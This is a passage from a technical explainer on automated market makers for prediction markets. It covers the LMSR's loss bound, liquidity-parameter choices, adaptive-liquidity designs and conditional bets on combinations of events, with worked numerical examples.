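where the maximum is over all probability forecasts p, and R is a convex function that the designer chooses. The forecast that achieves the maximum gives the market prices. Without R, the maximum would put all the probability on whichever outcome had sold the most shares, so R acts as a penalty that keeps the prices from jumping to extremes.

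For the LMSR, R is b Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is −b times the entropy of the prices. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the prices summing to one, makes each pᵢ proportional to exp(qᵢ/b), as in the original price formula.

The loss bound takes only a few steps. Let R(i) be the value of R when outcome i has probability 1. Since C is a maximum over all forecasts, it is at least as large as the value for this one, so C(q) ≥ qᵢ − R(i). With no shares sold, C(0) = −min R. The operator's loss is then

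qᵢ − C(q) + C(0) ≤ R(i) − min R.

For the LMSR, R(i) is zero, because ln 1 = 0 and p ln p approaches zero as p does. R reaches its minimum, −b ln n, when all the prices are equal, so the difference is b ln n.

Abernethy and colleagues also proved a sharper bound that subtracts a term for the distance between the final prices and the true outcome. For the LMSR, this term is b ln(1/fᵢ). Subtracting it from b ln n leaves b ln(nfᵢ), which is the operator's exact loss when the opening prices are equal.

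None of the five conditions guarantees that the worst-case loss is finite. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) therefore makes it a separate axiom, which requires the score of every possible forecast to exceed the opening forecast's score by no more than a fixed amount. Whether a market maker satisfies this axiom depends on how R behaves as a forecast approaches certainty. The penalties below are among those that Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, compared, leaving out constants that don't affect the loss:

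| Penalty R(p) | Worst-case loss | Can a price reach 0 or 1? |
|---|---|---|
| b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ (LMSR) | b ln n | No |
| b Σ pᵢ² (quadratic) | b(n − 1)/n | Yes |
| −b Σ ln pᵢ | No limit | No |

With the quadratic penalty, the operator can never lose more than b, however many outcomes there are. But a price can reach $1 and stay there, so a buyer would pay a dollar to get back a dollar at most. The third penalty prevents this by becoming infinite near certainty, but that makes the operator's possible loss infinite too. The LMSR's penalty is finite at certainty but has an infinitely steep slope there, so it keeps prices away from 0 and 1 while limiting the operator's loss. Abernethy and colleagues called it a "perfect example" of this combination.

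Agrawal and colleagues interpreted the penalty as the operator's willingness to pay for information. The LMSR's penalty, measured from its lowest value, equals b times the divergence of p from a forecast of equal probabilities. This is the most the operator will lose on average if p is the true distribution. For instance, an operator that opens at 50% is prepared to lose $36.81 on average to learn that the chance is 90%.

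An operator with no penalty maximizes its worst-case profit. It can't lose money, but it rejects every trade that might cause a loss, so traders have no incentive to share what they know.

### A dealer with constant expected utility

Chen and Pennock's cautious dealer, whose satisfaction with wealth m is −exp(−m/b), leads to the same bound. Let mⱼ be the dealer's profit if outcome j happens. At the start every mⱼ is zero, and the dealer considers all n outcomes equally likely. Keeping expected satisfaction constant means that

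(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ/b) = 1.

The terms in the sum are positive and add up to n, so none can be larger than n. Therefore exp(−mⱼ/b) ≤ n, and the loss −mⱼ is at most b ln n. If the dealer starts with unequal beliefs oⱼ, the same argument gives a bound of b ln(1/oⱼ).

The proof works because the dealer's satisfaction has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so no gain in other outcomes can make up for a large enough loss in one. A risk-neutral dealer's loss could grow without limit. If they thought the chance was 50%, they would keep selling shares at 50 cents forever, because each possible gain would balance an equal possible loss.

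Chen and Pennock proved that a dealer who keeps expected satisfaction constant has a bounded loss only if satisfaction has an upper limit but no lower one, as with the LMSR, or if it is undefined below some level of wealth. A dealer whose satisfaction is the logarithm of wealth meets the second condition. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so this dealer can never go into debt.

### Learning from experts

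The LMSR also resembles the Randomized Weighted Majority algorithm in its loss bound. In each round, the algorithm gives weights to N experts. Each expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm incurs the weighted average. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert, who is known only after the last round. A good algorithm has low regret even if an adversary chooses the losses.

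Chen and Vaughan turned a market maker into such an algorithm by treating each expert as an outcome. When an expert has a loss of ℓ, the algorithm updates the prices as if traders had sold εℓ shares in that outcome, where ε is a small number. The new prices become the experts' weights for the next round.

If the operator paid the price from before each trade for all the shares in it, its worst-case loss would equal ε times the algorithm's regret. The actual payments under the LMSR differ from this by at most ε²/b per round. Since the operator can't lose more than b ln N, after T rounds

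ε × regret ≤ b ln N + Tε²/b.

Dividing by ε and writing η for ε/b gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

Choosing η = √(ln N/T) minimizes the right side and limits the regret to 2√(T ln N), the standard bound for the algorithm. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 303, or about 0.03 per round.

The argument also works in reverse, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* had shown earlier. Multiplying the regret bound by ε, which equals bη, gives a bound of b ln N + bη²T on the operator's loss. If traders split the same total number of shares into ten times as many trades, η becomes ten times smaller and T ten times larger, so the second term falls to a tenth of its size. As the trades shrink toward zero, the bound approaches b ln N.

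The second term appears because a learning algorithm has to fix its weights before it sees the losses, whereas the LMSR raises the price continuously during a purchase. Suppose an operator with b at $100 instead priced all the shares in a trade at the price just before it. A trader could buy 20 shares at 50 cents for $10.00, raising the price to 55 cents, and then sell them back for $11.00. The trader could repeat this indefinitely, so the operator's loss would have no limit.

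Abernethy and colleagues extended the connection to every market maker in their framework. Each market maker corresponds to an algorithm that gives more weight to the experts with the best records, subject to a penalty for relying too heavily on any of them. The penalty is the function R, up to a scaling factor. Negative entropy gives Randomized Weighted Majority, and a quadratic penalty gives online gradient descent, another standard learning algorithm.

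### Why the LMSR became the baseline

These results help explain why researchers usually define and measure new market makers against the LMSR. The LMSR is a special case of every framework, so researchers can normally check a theorem about scoring rules, cautious dealers or learning algorithms against a known result for the LMSR. The conditions that Abernethy and colleagues proposed for all market makers began as a list of the LMSR's desirable properties.

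The LMSR is also easy to work with because it has one-line formulas for the price, the cost and the worst-case loss. Chen and Pennock couldn't find an explicit cost function for some of the alternatives, so those need numerical methods to price each trade. In 2026 Moshrefi and colleagues still tested their new market maker against two versions of the LMSR.

The LMSR is the baseline, but the quadratic rule has a lower worst-case loss for the same b. At b = $100, the quadratic rule's worst-case loss is $50 instead of $69.31 for two outcomes, and $90 instead of $230.26 for ten. But b affects prices differently under the two rules, so a fair comparison also has to consider how much a trade moves the price under each.

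### Where the bound fails

The bound grows slowly with the number of outcomes. Gao, Chen and Pennock point out in *Betting on the Real Line* that with infinitely many outcomes, such as every whole number of printers a company might sell, the LMSR's worst-case loss is infinite. Unequal opening prices don't help, because infinitely many prices can add up to 1 only if some are arbitrarily close to zero.

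The expected loss can still be finite. If the opening prices are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy formula gives an expected loss of $138.63. An operator could reasonably expect to lose about that much, but could not guarantee that it would never lose a million dollars.

Quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, cause the same difficulty. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be between 0 and 100 degrees, people can bet on any range, and the market opens with equal prices for ranges of equal width. If traders become sure of the right one-degree range, the operator can lose up to $460.52. If they become sure of the right hundredth of a degree, it can lose up to $921.03, and the possible loss keeps growing as the range narrows.

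Gao and colleagues proved that requiring every bet to cover at least one degree doesn't limit the operator's loss. Suppose one trader bets on 19.01 to 20.01 degrees and another on 20 to 21. If both buy enough shares, nearly all the probability ends up in the hundredth of a degree where the bets overlap. By making the overlap smaller, traders can make the operator's possible loss as large as they like.

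*Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021) proposes running several LMSR markets side by side, at different levels of detail and with different values of b. The operator can choose these values so that the total loss is finite. For example, suppose the first market divides the range into 2 intervals, the second into 4, the third into 8 and so on, and b starts at $100 and halves each time. Even with infinitely many markets, the worst-case losses add up to $277.26. The drawback is that small bets move prices a long way in the most detailed markets.

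The bound also assumes that the operator calculates every payment exactly. Rounding errors that repeatedly favor traders can push the operator's loss above the bound, and using estimated prices carries a similar risk.

Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on a college basketball tournament, used the LMSR with 2⁶³ possible outcomes. With b at $100 and equal opening prices, the worst-case loss would be only $4,366.83. The software couldn't sum over that many outcomes, so it estimated prices from random samples. As Abernethy and colleagues note, two such estimates can differ even when nothing in the market has changed, and traders can profit from the difference at the operator's expense.

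Price limits can remove the bound too. Suppose an operator caps the price of a share at 95 cents but keeps selling to anyone who wants to buy. If the outcome happens, the operator loses at least 5 cents on every share sold at that price, and it might sell any number of them. Abernethy and colleagues proved that the loss is unbounded whenever the prices cannot approach the true payoffs.

Letting prices go out of range is safer for the operator. Under the quadratic rule without price limits, a trader can push a price above $1, and the next trader can make a certain profit by selling. The first trader pays for that profit by buying shares for more than they could ever be worth, so the operator's worst-case loss doesn't increase.

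The bound also requires every change in price to come from a trade that someone pays for. Suppose the price is 50%, a trader buys until it reaches 70%, and the operator then resets it to 50% by hand. If the answer is Yes, that trader makes $33.65. If other traders repeat this until there have been ten rounds, the operator owes $336.47 in profits, nearly five times the supposed maximum. The prices in the middle no longer cancel, because each trade starts below the price where the last one ended.

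This can happen by design in markets on combinations of events. In Moshrefi and colleagues' system, a bet on one event automatically changes the prices of combinations that include it, even though nobody has bought shares in those combinations. They warn that traders might find cycles of trades that repeatedly take money from the operator, and leave preventing such attacks to future work.

Finally, the operator relies on losing traders to pay what they owe. Suppose the price is 50% and Alice, who has no money, sells Yes shares short until the price falls to 1%. She receives $68.31 for 459.51 shares and promises to pay $1 for each if the answer is Yes. Bob then buys 919.02 Yes shares for $459.51, raising the price to 99%. If the answer is Yes, the operator owes Bob $919.02.

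The operator loses $68.31, just within the bound, if Alice pays the $459.51 she owes, and $527.82 if she doesn't. An operator can prevent the larger loss by making traders deposit enough to cover their worst outcome before each trade, though checking that the deposits are sufficient becomes difficult when people bet on many related events.

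## The liquidity parameter and attempts to let it vary

The operator of an LMSR has to choose b before trading begins. This one number sets the depth of the market (how much people can trade before the price moves far), the effect of each trade on the price, and the most the operator can lose. For a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the consequences are:

| b | Price after someone spends $20 on Yes | Cost of raising Yes to 90% | Expected profit from doing so, for a 90% believer | Operator's worst-case loss |
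|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 93.2% | $16.09 | $3.68 | $6.93 |
| $100 | 59.1% | $160.94 | $36.81 | $69.31 |
| $1,000 | 51.0% | $1,609.44 | $368.06 | $693.15 |

If b is $10, one casual bettor can make an open question look almost settled. Traders have more reason to do research when b is $1,000, but together they may not have enough money to move the price to where they think it belongs. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) call the choice of b "more art than science" in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*.

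The effect of a trade also stays the same however busy the market becomes. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (Li and Vaughan, 2013) compares two states of a market on a US presidential election. In one, traders have bought 100 Democrat shares and no Republican shares; in the other, they have bought 10,100 and 10,000. With b at $100, the Democrat's price is 73.1% in both, and the same trade would move it equally far, although the second market has seen about 200 times as much buying. In the blog post *Automated Market Makers and Liquidity* (2013), the trader Bayesian Investor complains that a fixed amount of liquidity is either too much at the start or too little later.

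If traders keep disagreeing, the price never settles. Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues calculated how far it swings in *A Bayesian Market Maker* (2012). With b at $100 and an equilibrium of 50%, buying 20 shares moves the price to 55%, and selling 20 moves it to 45%. Raising b to $1,000 narrows the range to between 49.5% and 50.5%, but multiplies the market maker's worst-case loss by ten.

### Prices near 0 and 1

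The exact effect of a trade follows from the price formula. Taking logarithms gives

ln pᵢ = qᵢ/b − ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

Differentiating both sides with respect to qᵢ gives (1/pᵢ) ∂pᵢ/∂qᵢ = 1/b − pᵢ/b, and therefore

∂pᵢ/∂qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/b.

Doubling b halves the slope of price against shares bought at every price. The slope is steepest at 50% and approaches zero as the price nears 0% or 100%. With b at $100, one share moves a price of 99% by a hundredth of a percentage point.

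Moving a price from 98% to 99% therefore takes 70.33 shares, which cost $69.31. The trader wins $1.02 if the answer is Yes and loses $69.31 if it is No. A trader who believes the chance is 99% expects to make 31 cents. If the question takes a year to resolve, the same money would earn $2.77 in a savings account that pays 4%.

Interest of this kind puts a ceiling on the price. Even a trader who is certain of Yes earns only (1 − p)/p on the last dollar spent, and this falls below 4% once the price passes 96.2%. Paying interest on traders' deposits would raise the ceiling, but changing b wouldn't, because b multiplies the possible gain and loss equally.

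Trades that move a price away from 0 or 1 are cheap. Anyone can raise a long shot from 1% to 2% by risking $1.02 to win $69.31, but a trader who wants to correct the mistake has to risk $69.31 to win $1.02. Prices near 0 and 1 are thus likely to be less extreme than what informed traders believe. The problem is how much money the trader has to tie up, not the rate the scoring rule pays for information. A correct move from 98% to 99% supplies only about 0.003 nats of information, for which the operator pays its usual rate.

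### Three sources of forecast error

Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, offer a more systematic way to think about b. They split the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

- sampling error, the gap between the true probability and the price at which the traders would settle if they dealt only with one another;
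- market-maker bias, the gap between that price and the one at which they would stop trading with the market maker;
- convergence error, the gap between that second price and the current one.

Their traders are risk-averse in the same way as Chen and Pennock's cautious dealer. Each has a risk tolerance, an amount of money that plays the same role as the dealer's b. The traders' beliefs are fixed, so they learn nothing from the price. This is a serious simplification, because prediction markets are supposed to pool information.

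Sampling error comes from traders' mistakes and does not depend on b. It shrinks as the number of traders grows, provided their mistakes are independent.

The bias does depend on b. Let W be the sum of all the traders' risk tolerances. For a yes-or-no LMSR that opens at 50%, the equilibrium condition simplifies to

final log-odds = W/(W + b) × the log-odds the traders would reach on their own.

The market maker affects the price like one more trader with risk tolerance b and a fixed belief that the chance is 50%. Suppose ten traders have risk tolerances of $100 each and would settle at 80% without the market maker. With the market maker, the price settles at 79.8% if b is $10, 77.9% if b is $100, and 66.7% if b is $1,000.

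A small b reduces the bias but slows the market's approach to equilibrium. One of these traders who believes the chance is 90%, owns no shares and finds the price at 80% would like to own 81 shares at that price. With b at $10, buying 7 shares raises the price to 89.3%, and the trader has to wait for others to bring it down before buying more. With b at $100, the trader can buy 41 shares on the first visit.

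Dudík and colleagues proved that for small b the bias is proportional to b, and so is the fraction of the remaining convergence error that each trade removes. In their simulated market of ten traders and five outcomes, the formula implies that cutting (roughly) the squared convergence error by a factor of ten takes about 160 trades when b is 7% of one trader's risk tolerance, and about 1,150 when it is 1%. The best b was therefore higher in markets that stopped after 100 trades than in markets that ran for 1,000.

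The practical advice is to set b in proportion to the cash that traders are willing to risk. If an operator expects ten times as much money in the market, it can multiply b by ten without increasing the bias. But few operators know this amount before the market opens.

The same analysis gives the LMSR a modest advantage over running a separate yes-or-no market for each outcome, where nothing forces the prices to add up to 1. For equal bias, neither arrangement needs more than about twice as many trades as the other. But with ten outcomes and the LMSR's b set to $100, the worst-case loss is at least $346.57 for the separate markets, compared with $230.26 for the LMSR.

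### Letting b grow with the market

An operator who can't predict how much people will trade might try to adjust b while the market is open, but the two obvious methods both fail.

The operator can keep the share counts and change b in the formula. Suppose traders have bought 100 Yes shares with b at $100, so the price is 73.1%. Raising b to $200 lowers the price to 62.2%, even though there is no new information. Othman and colleagues considered a version in which the operator charges a 3% fee, keeps 1% and uses the other 2% to increase b. They rejected it because it pulls every price towards 1/n, and because traders who split their orders would get different results from those who don't.

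Alternatively, the operator can hold the price steady while changing b. Suppose a trader buys Yes from 50% to 70% for $51.08, waits until b rises from $100 to $200, and sells the same shares back for $55.35. The trader makes a risk-free profit of $4.27.

Othman and colleagues avoided both problems by making b part of the cost function:

C(q) = b(q) ln Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b(q)), where b(q) = α Σᵢ qᵢ.

The constant α is positive, so b grows with the number of shares outstanding. A trade still costs the change in C, so the rule remains path independent. Share counts can't be negative or all zero, so the operator opens the market with a few shares in each outcome.

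Their price formula is long but simplifies. Let sᵢ be the price that an ordinary LMSR would quote with b at its current value. Then

pᵢ = sᵢ + αH, where H = −Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ.

H is the entropy of the ordinary LMSR prices. Each outcome's price is αH higher than under the LMSR, so the prices add up to 1 + αnH. Since entropy lies between 0 and ln n, the total lies between 1 and 1 + αn ln n, reaching the maximum when all outcomes have sold equally. With α at 0.05 and two outcomes, a complete set of shares costs up to $1.07 and pays $1.

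The surcharge lets the operator make money. As with the LMSR, C(q) is never less than qᵢ, so the operator's loss, C(q₀) − C(q) + qᵢ, is never more than C(q₀), where q₀ is the set of starting shares. The operator profits whatever happens if

C(q) − maxᵢ qᵢ > C(q₀).

Suppose α is 0.05 and the market starts with one share in each of two outcomes, so that C(q₀) is $1.07. Once 1,000 shares are outstanding, the results are:

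| Yes shares / No shares | Price of Yes | Price of No | Operator's profit in the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 53.5% | 53.5% | $33.59 |
| 550 / 450 | 89.9% | 13.7% | $5.28 |
| 600 / 400 | 98.7% | 2.2% | −$0.16 |

The operator is therefore guaranteed a profit unless the closing prices make one outcome almost certain. These figures assume that the operator must pay out on the starting shares. If nobody owns them, the operator is $1 better off in every row, and its loss can't exceed b(q₀) ln n, which is 7 cents here. An LMSR with b fixed at its opening value has the same limit.

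The low risk makes trading expensive for the first traders. In this example b starts at 10 cents, so the first person to buy one Yes share pays 93 cents and pushes the price above 99%. Once 500 shares have been sold on each side, one more share moves the price by half a percentage point, and at 5,000 on each side it moves the price by a twentieth of a point. An operator can reduce these early price jumps by starting with more shares, but this increases the possible loss.

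Othman and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding on a commission. Bookmakers usually take between 5% and 20%, and a maximum commission of v with n outcomes requires α = v/(n ln n). For a 10% maximum, α is 0.072 with two outcomes and 0.0043 with ten. They think a commission is easier to choose than b, which is probably true for a commercial operator.

The commission makes the market's forecast less precise. The operator has to forbid short sales, because otherwise a trader could sell a complete set for $1.07 and owe only $1. Traders who doubt Yes must buy No instead. At 53.5 cents for either side, someone who thinks the chance is anywhere between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to trade, so prices don't reflect that person's estimate. Li and Vaughan proved that every buy-only market maker in a broad class must leave some beliefs unexpressed in this way if its liquidity adapts.

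### Three properties that cannot coexist

The prices add up to more than $1 because any other choice would have violated a simple theorem. Othman and colleagues proved that no market maker can combine the following:

- path independence;
- liquidity sensitivity, meaning that prices respond to how many shares people have bought across all the outcomes, and not only to the differences between them;
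- translation invariance, meaning that adding $1 to the payoff in every outcome adds exactly $1 to the cost.

The proof takes two steps. Path independence guarantees that a cost function exists. Translation invariance then says that for any number k,

C(q₁ + k, …, qₙ + k) = C(q₁, …, qₙ) + k.

Differentiating both sides with respect to qᵢ removes the k on the right, so the price of outcome i is the same before and after traders buy k complete sets. This is why 10,000 extra shares on each side changed nothing in the election example.

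The 2010 design gains the liquidity sensitivity that the LMSR lacks by giving up translation invariance. Othman and colleagues considered translation invariance the least natural of the three properties to require, since ordinary bookmakers don't offer a set of bets that covers every outcome at cost. Losing it is more awkward for a forecaster, who has to turn prices that add up to, say, $1.07 back into probabilities.

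### Slow responses to news

A market that grows deeper also becomes more expensive to correct. With α at 0.05 and 500 shares sold on each side, traders can raise Yes from 53.5% to 89.9% for $83.51. Once 5,000 shares have been sold on each side, the same move costs $835.06. The higher cost is useful if earlier trading has produced a good estimate, but a sudden event can make that trading irrelevant.

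Brahma and colleagues tested this with simulated traders who each bought or sold one share according to a noisy estimate of its value. When the value jumped partway through, the LMSR's price adjusted quickly, while the liquidity-sensitive version's price lagged well behind. When the value was stable, the LMSR's price was too responsive and kept fluctuating around it.

The Bayesian market maker is an alternative that doesn't use a cost function. It keeps an estimate of the share's value and a measure of its own uncertainty, and updates both when a trader accepts or declines a price. It also checks whether its recent trades would have been more likely if its uncertainty were twice as large. After a long run of purchases, they would have been, so the market maker doubles its uncertainty and the next trades move its price further.

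In 1,000 simulated markets where shares paid up to 100 points, this market maker earned 2,081 points on average, while an LMSR with a similar bid-ask spread lost 2,457. Its price was typically 2.9 points from the true value, compared with 5.4 for the LMSR. It also made more money than the LMSR in five of six experiments with human traders. The experiments had only 9 to 17 participants each, and in one of them about 30,000 of the market maker's 47,232 points of profit came from a single person who was willing to buy at 100.

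The Bayesian market maker has no limit on its losses. In another set of simulations it once lost 689,536 points, while the LMSR could have lost at most 10,397. An operator with a fixed budget could hardly accept that risk, even if the average results were good. Brahma and colleagues suspect that every market maker faces some trade-off between stability in quiet times, quick adjustment after news, liquidity and possible loss.

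### Pricing by volume

Another approach is to track trading volume separately. Othman and Sandholm (2012), in *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings*, add a charge to each trade and use the proceeds to make the market more liquid. After s shares have changed hands, the operator has collected α ln(s + 1) in charges. With α at $1, the first 1,000 shares bring in $6.91, and the next one costs a tenth of a cent extra. The operator's loss is bounded, and the bid-ask spread shrinks towards zero as trading continues, whereas in the 2010 design it never falls below a fixed minimum.

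Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, generalized this idea to cost functions that depend on both the share counts and the volume of trade. Besides a finite worst-case loss, no riskless profits and prices that never fall when people buy, they wanted two properties that depend on volume:

- a trade of any given size has less and less effect on prices as volume grows;
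- the bid-ask spread approaches zero as volume grows.

They proved that no market maker with two or more kinds of share can have all five if it sets prices only from the history of trades. Suppose people buy an enormous number of complete sets in a yes-or-no market. The operator can't charge more than $1 for a set, because with a vanishing spread and prices that don't fall, somebody could eventually sell sets back for more than they are worth. So the operator has earned nothing, but volume is now so high that even an order for a million shares barely moves the price. Either Yes or No must cost about 50 cents or less, so a trader can buy a million shares of it and the operator stands to lose half a million dollars. The same argument works for a billion shares, so the loss has no limit.

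Each known design drops one of the properties:

| Design | What it gives up | Suitable for bets on combinations of events? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost functions, including the LMSR | Liquidity that grows with volume | Yes |
| The 2012 design of Othman and Sandholm | Buying never lowers the price | No |
| The buy-only markets of Li and Vaughan | A spread that approaches zero | No |
| The "perspective market" of 2014 | Buying never lowers the price | Yes |

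A price that can fall when people buy is odd in a forecasting tool. The 2014 design sometimes satisfies a weaker condition on the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Giving up the shrinking spread seems more acceptable, because the spread then pays for the extra liquidity.

### A mixture that learns

Tying liquidity to volume means that a market can get deeper but never shallower. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, let it move both ways. Their market maker combines M cost functions, for instance LMSRs with different values of b, into one:

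C(q; w) = (1/β) ln Σₖ wₖ exp(βCₖ(q)).

The weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1, and β is a positive constant. The market's prices are a weighted average of the prices that the separate cost functions would give. A cost function has more influence on this average when its wₖ or Cₖ(q) is higher.

Each trade has three steps:

1. A trader's order changes the share counts from q to q′.
2. A learning algorithm changes the weights from w to w′.
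3. The trader pays C(q′; w′) − C(q; w), plus a fee.

The fee equals the largest drop in C that the new weights could cause at any share counts, or zero if they don't lower C anywhere. Without the fee, traders could profit without risk when the weights change, much like the trader who waited for b to rise.

The operator's loss stays bounded because the intermediate values of C still cancel. For a mixture of LMSRs that opens with no shares sold, the bound is C(0; w₁) + (ln M)/β, where w₁ is the opening set of weights. With two LMSRs whose b values are $10 and $100, equal opening weights and β at 0.1, the operator of a yes-or-no market can lose at most $69.33, two cents more than with the $100 LMSR alone.

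Traders bear some of the cost of this flexibility. Suppose someone buys a tiny number of shares in this market at 50%, and the algorithm responds by raising the weight on the larger LMSR from 50% to 60%. That raises C by $1.82, which the trader pays on top of the price of the shares. If the weight falls to 40% instead, C drops by $2.22, but the fee cancels the saving. Nueve and colleagues acknowledge that such charges can make small trades unprofitable, and their guarantee that larger trades can still be profitable assumes that the weights change gently.

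The algorithm scores each cost function after every trade, and a low score is good. One part of the score is slippage, the extra amount that a trader pays because the price moves during the trade. The other is liability, the most the operator could lose on the current share counts at that cost function's prices. For a purchase of 20 Yes shares at 50%, the two LMSRs compare as follows:

| b | Slippage | Liability |
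|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.34 | $5.66 |
| $100 | $0.50 | $9.50 |

The operator decides how much each part matters. The algorithm then shifts weight towards the cost functions that have been scoring well, as in learning from experts.

Nueve and colleagues compare the market's total score with that of the best sequence of cost functions, chosen in hindsight with a limited number of switches. Over T trades the difference grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average difference per trade approaches zero. This result requires the cost functions to differ clearly enough for one of them to dominate the weights after an initial period, and the total cost of changing the weights to remain limited. The bound applies only to the score and doesn't show that prices become more accurate or that traders are better off.

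In a simulated yes-or-no market with a shallow and a deep LMSR, liquidity fell when orders kept coming from one side and rose when small purchases and sales alternated. This could help with the slow response to news, because news tends to produce one-sided buying and a shallower market lets the price move faster. But the operator's exposure during one-sided trading stayed close to that of the deep market, so the switch seems to have saved the operator little. The simulated orders followed a script, and nobody has yet shown how the mechanism performs with traders who try to exploit its changes in liquidity.

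All these designs rely on a single operator to put up the money and bear the losses. Abernethy and colleagues describe the market maker as a "central authority" that takes part in every trade, and note that in ordinary financial markets heavier trading can attract additional liquidity providers. The adaptive market makers change how the operator's money affects prices, but don't let anyone else add to it.

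## Bets on combinations of events

An operator usually has more than one question, and the answers are often related. Hanson gave examples in 2003: the chance of war if national income falls, a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive, and a patient's lifespan under a particular treatment. The last two could guide a decision directly. Separate markets on war and income can't supply the first forecast, because their prices give the chance of each event but not how one depends on the other.

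Hanson therefore designed the LMSR for joint forecasts, which give a probability to every combination of answers. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations, or joint states, ten questions have 1,024, and N questions have 2^N. Exactly one joint state will happen, so the states can be the outcomes of a single LMSR, with the same formulas as before. A share in any event is a bundle of one share in each state where the event happens, and its price is the sum of those states' prices. Traders can bet on any set of states, such as all those where at least three of the ten answers are Yes.

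Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) explain in *ParlayMarket* why an operator can't safely price combinations by multiplying the prices from separate markets. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, but either both will happen or neither will. Multiplying their prices values a share in both at 25 cents, but it is worth 50 cents on average. Buying the combination doesn't change the prices in the separate markets, so an informed trader can keep buying at 25 cents and the operator's loss has no limit.

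### A bet on Tuesday given Monday

Hanson illustrated conditional bets with the weather. Suppose a market covers rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday, b is $100, and all four states open at 25%. A forecaster has no opinion about Monday but thinks wet weather tends to last. She estimates an 80% chance of rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, while the market's prices imply 50%.

She buys 47.00 shares in "rain on both days" and sells 91.63 shares in "rain on Monday only". The sale pays for the purchase, so no money changes hands. She gains $47.00 if it rains on both days, loses $91.63 if it rains only on Monday, and breaks even if Monday is dry. This gain and loss are the same as for moving a single forecast from 50% to 80%. By her own estimate, she makes $19.27 on average if it rains on Monday, so she expects to profit whatever the chance of rain that day.

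Chen, Goel and Pennock (2008), in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments*, give the general recipe. Let r be the current probability of A given B. To buy Q conditional shares in A given B, a trader

- sells b ln(1 − r + r exp(Q/b)) shares in "B without A";
- buys Q minus that number of shares in "A and B".

In the example, Q is 138.63. The most the trader can lose, in dollars, equals the number of shares sold, so the operator can collect that amount in advance. The forecaster pays $91.63. She receives $138.63 if it rains on both days and nothing if it rains only on Monday. If Monday is dry, she gets her $91.63 back. A conditional share is therefore an ordinary share with a refund if the condition isn't met, and its cost is given by the usual formula with r as the starting price.

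A second trader now makes an ordinary bet that raises the chance of rain on Monday from 50% to 60%. The trader buys 40.55 shares in each of the two states with rain on Monday, for a total of $22.31.

| | Opening | After the bet on Tuesday given Monday | After the bet on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| Rain on Monday only | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| Rain on Tuesday only | 25% | 25% | 20% |
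| Dry on both days | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Chance of rain on Monday | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of rain on Tuesday | 50% | 65% | 68% |
| Chance of rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The conditional bet leaves Monday's price alone. The ordinary bet on Monday raises Tuesday's price from 65% to 68%, because the market already links the two days. Chen and colleagues give a formula for such knock-on effects. When someone buys Q shares in an event A, the price of any other event B changes by the factor

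[1 + (exp(Q/b) − 1)P(A|B)] / [1 + (exp(Q/b) − 1)P(A)].

The price of B rises if B makes A more likely, falls if B makes A less likely, and stays the same if the two are independent.

### What combinations cost the operator

Hanson claimed that a joint market covering every combination of events costs the operator no more than separate markets on each event, provided b is the same. The argument uses the operator's expected loss when traders become certain of the answer, which is b times the entropy of the opening forecast. The entropy of a joint forecast is at most the sum of the entropies of the separate forecasts, with equality only if the events are independent. When events are related, the answer to one question gives partial information about the other, and the operator of a joint market doesn't pay for that information twice.

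For example, if an operator believes the probabilities in the middle column of the table (40%, 10%, 25% and 25%) and opens a market at those prices, its expected loss is $128.99. Separate markets opening at 50% for Monday and 65% for Tuesday have a combined expected loss of $134.06.

If all the states open at equal prices, the expected loss and the worst-case loss are both Nb ln 2, the same as for N separate markets that open at 50%. With b at $100, both losses are $138.63 for two questions and $693.15 for ten.

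Rana and colleagues state instead that the worst-case loss of a market maker covering all combinations grows exponentially with the number of events. That is true if the operator funds a separate market for each combination. Ten events give 1,023 combinations of one or more events, and running a yes-or-no market on each with b at $100 would put at least $70,909 at risk. With a single LMSR that opens with equal prices and keeps b fixed, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the number of events, although the computation can grow exponentially.

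Hanson's claim covers only the expected loss. Suppose an operator is nearly sure that either both of two events will happen or neither will, and opens the four states at 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. Each event then has a 50% chance overall.

| | Two separate markets | One joint market |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, if the operator's beliefs are right | $138.63 | $79.12 |
| Average loss, if the events are in fact independent | $138.63 | $265.93 |
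| Worst-case loss | $138.63 | $460.52 |

The joint market costs the operator much less on average if the operator is right about the connection. But its worst-case loss is 4.61b, against 1.39b for the separate markets, because one of the 1% states could turn out to be true. In the summary of his 2003 design, Hanson guaranteed a bound on the expected loss in general, and a bound on the exact loss only for equal opening prices.

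An operator can avoid the extra risk by opening the market as if the events were independent, with each state's price equal to the product of the prices of its parts. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the worst-case loss is then exactly the sum of the worst-case losses for the separate markets. Traders can still supply information about how the events are connected, and what the operator pays for it is included in that maximum loss.

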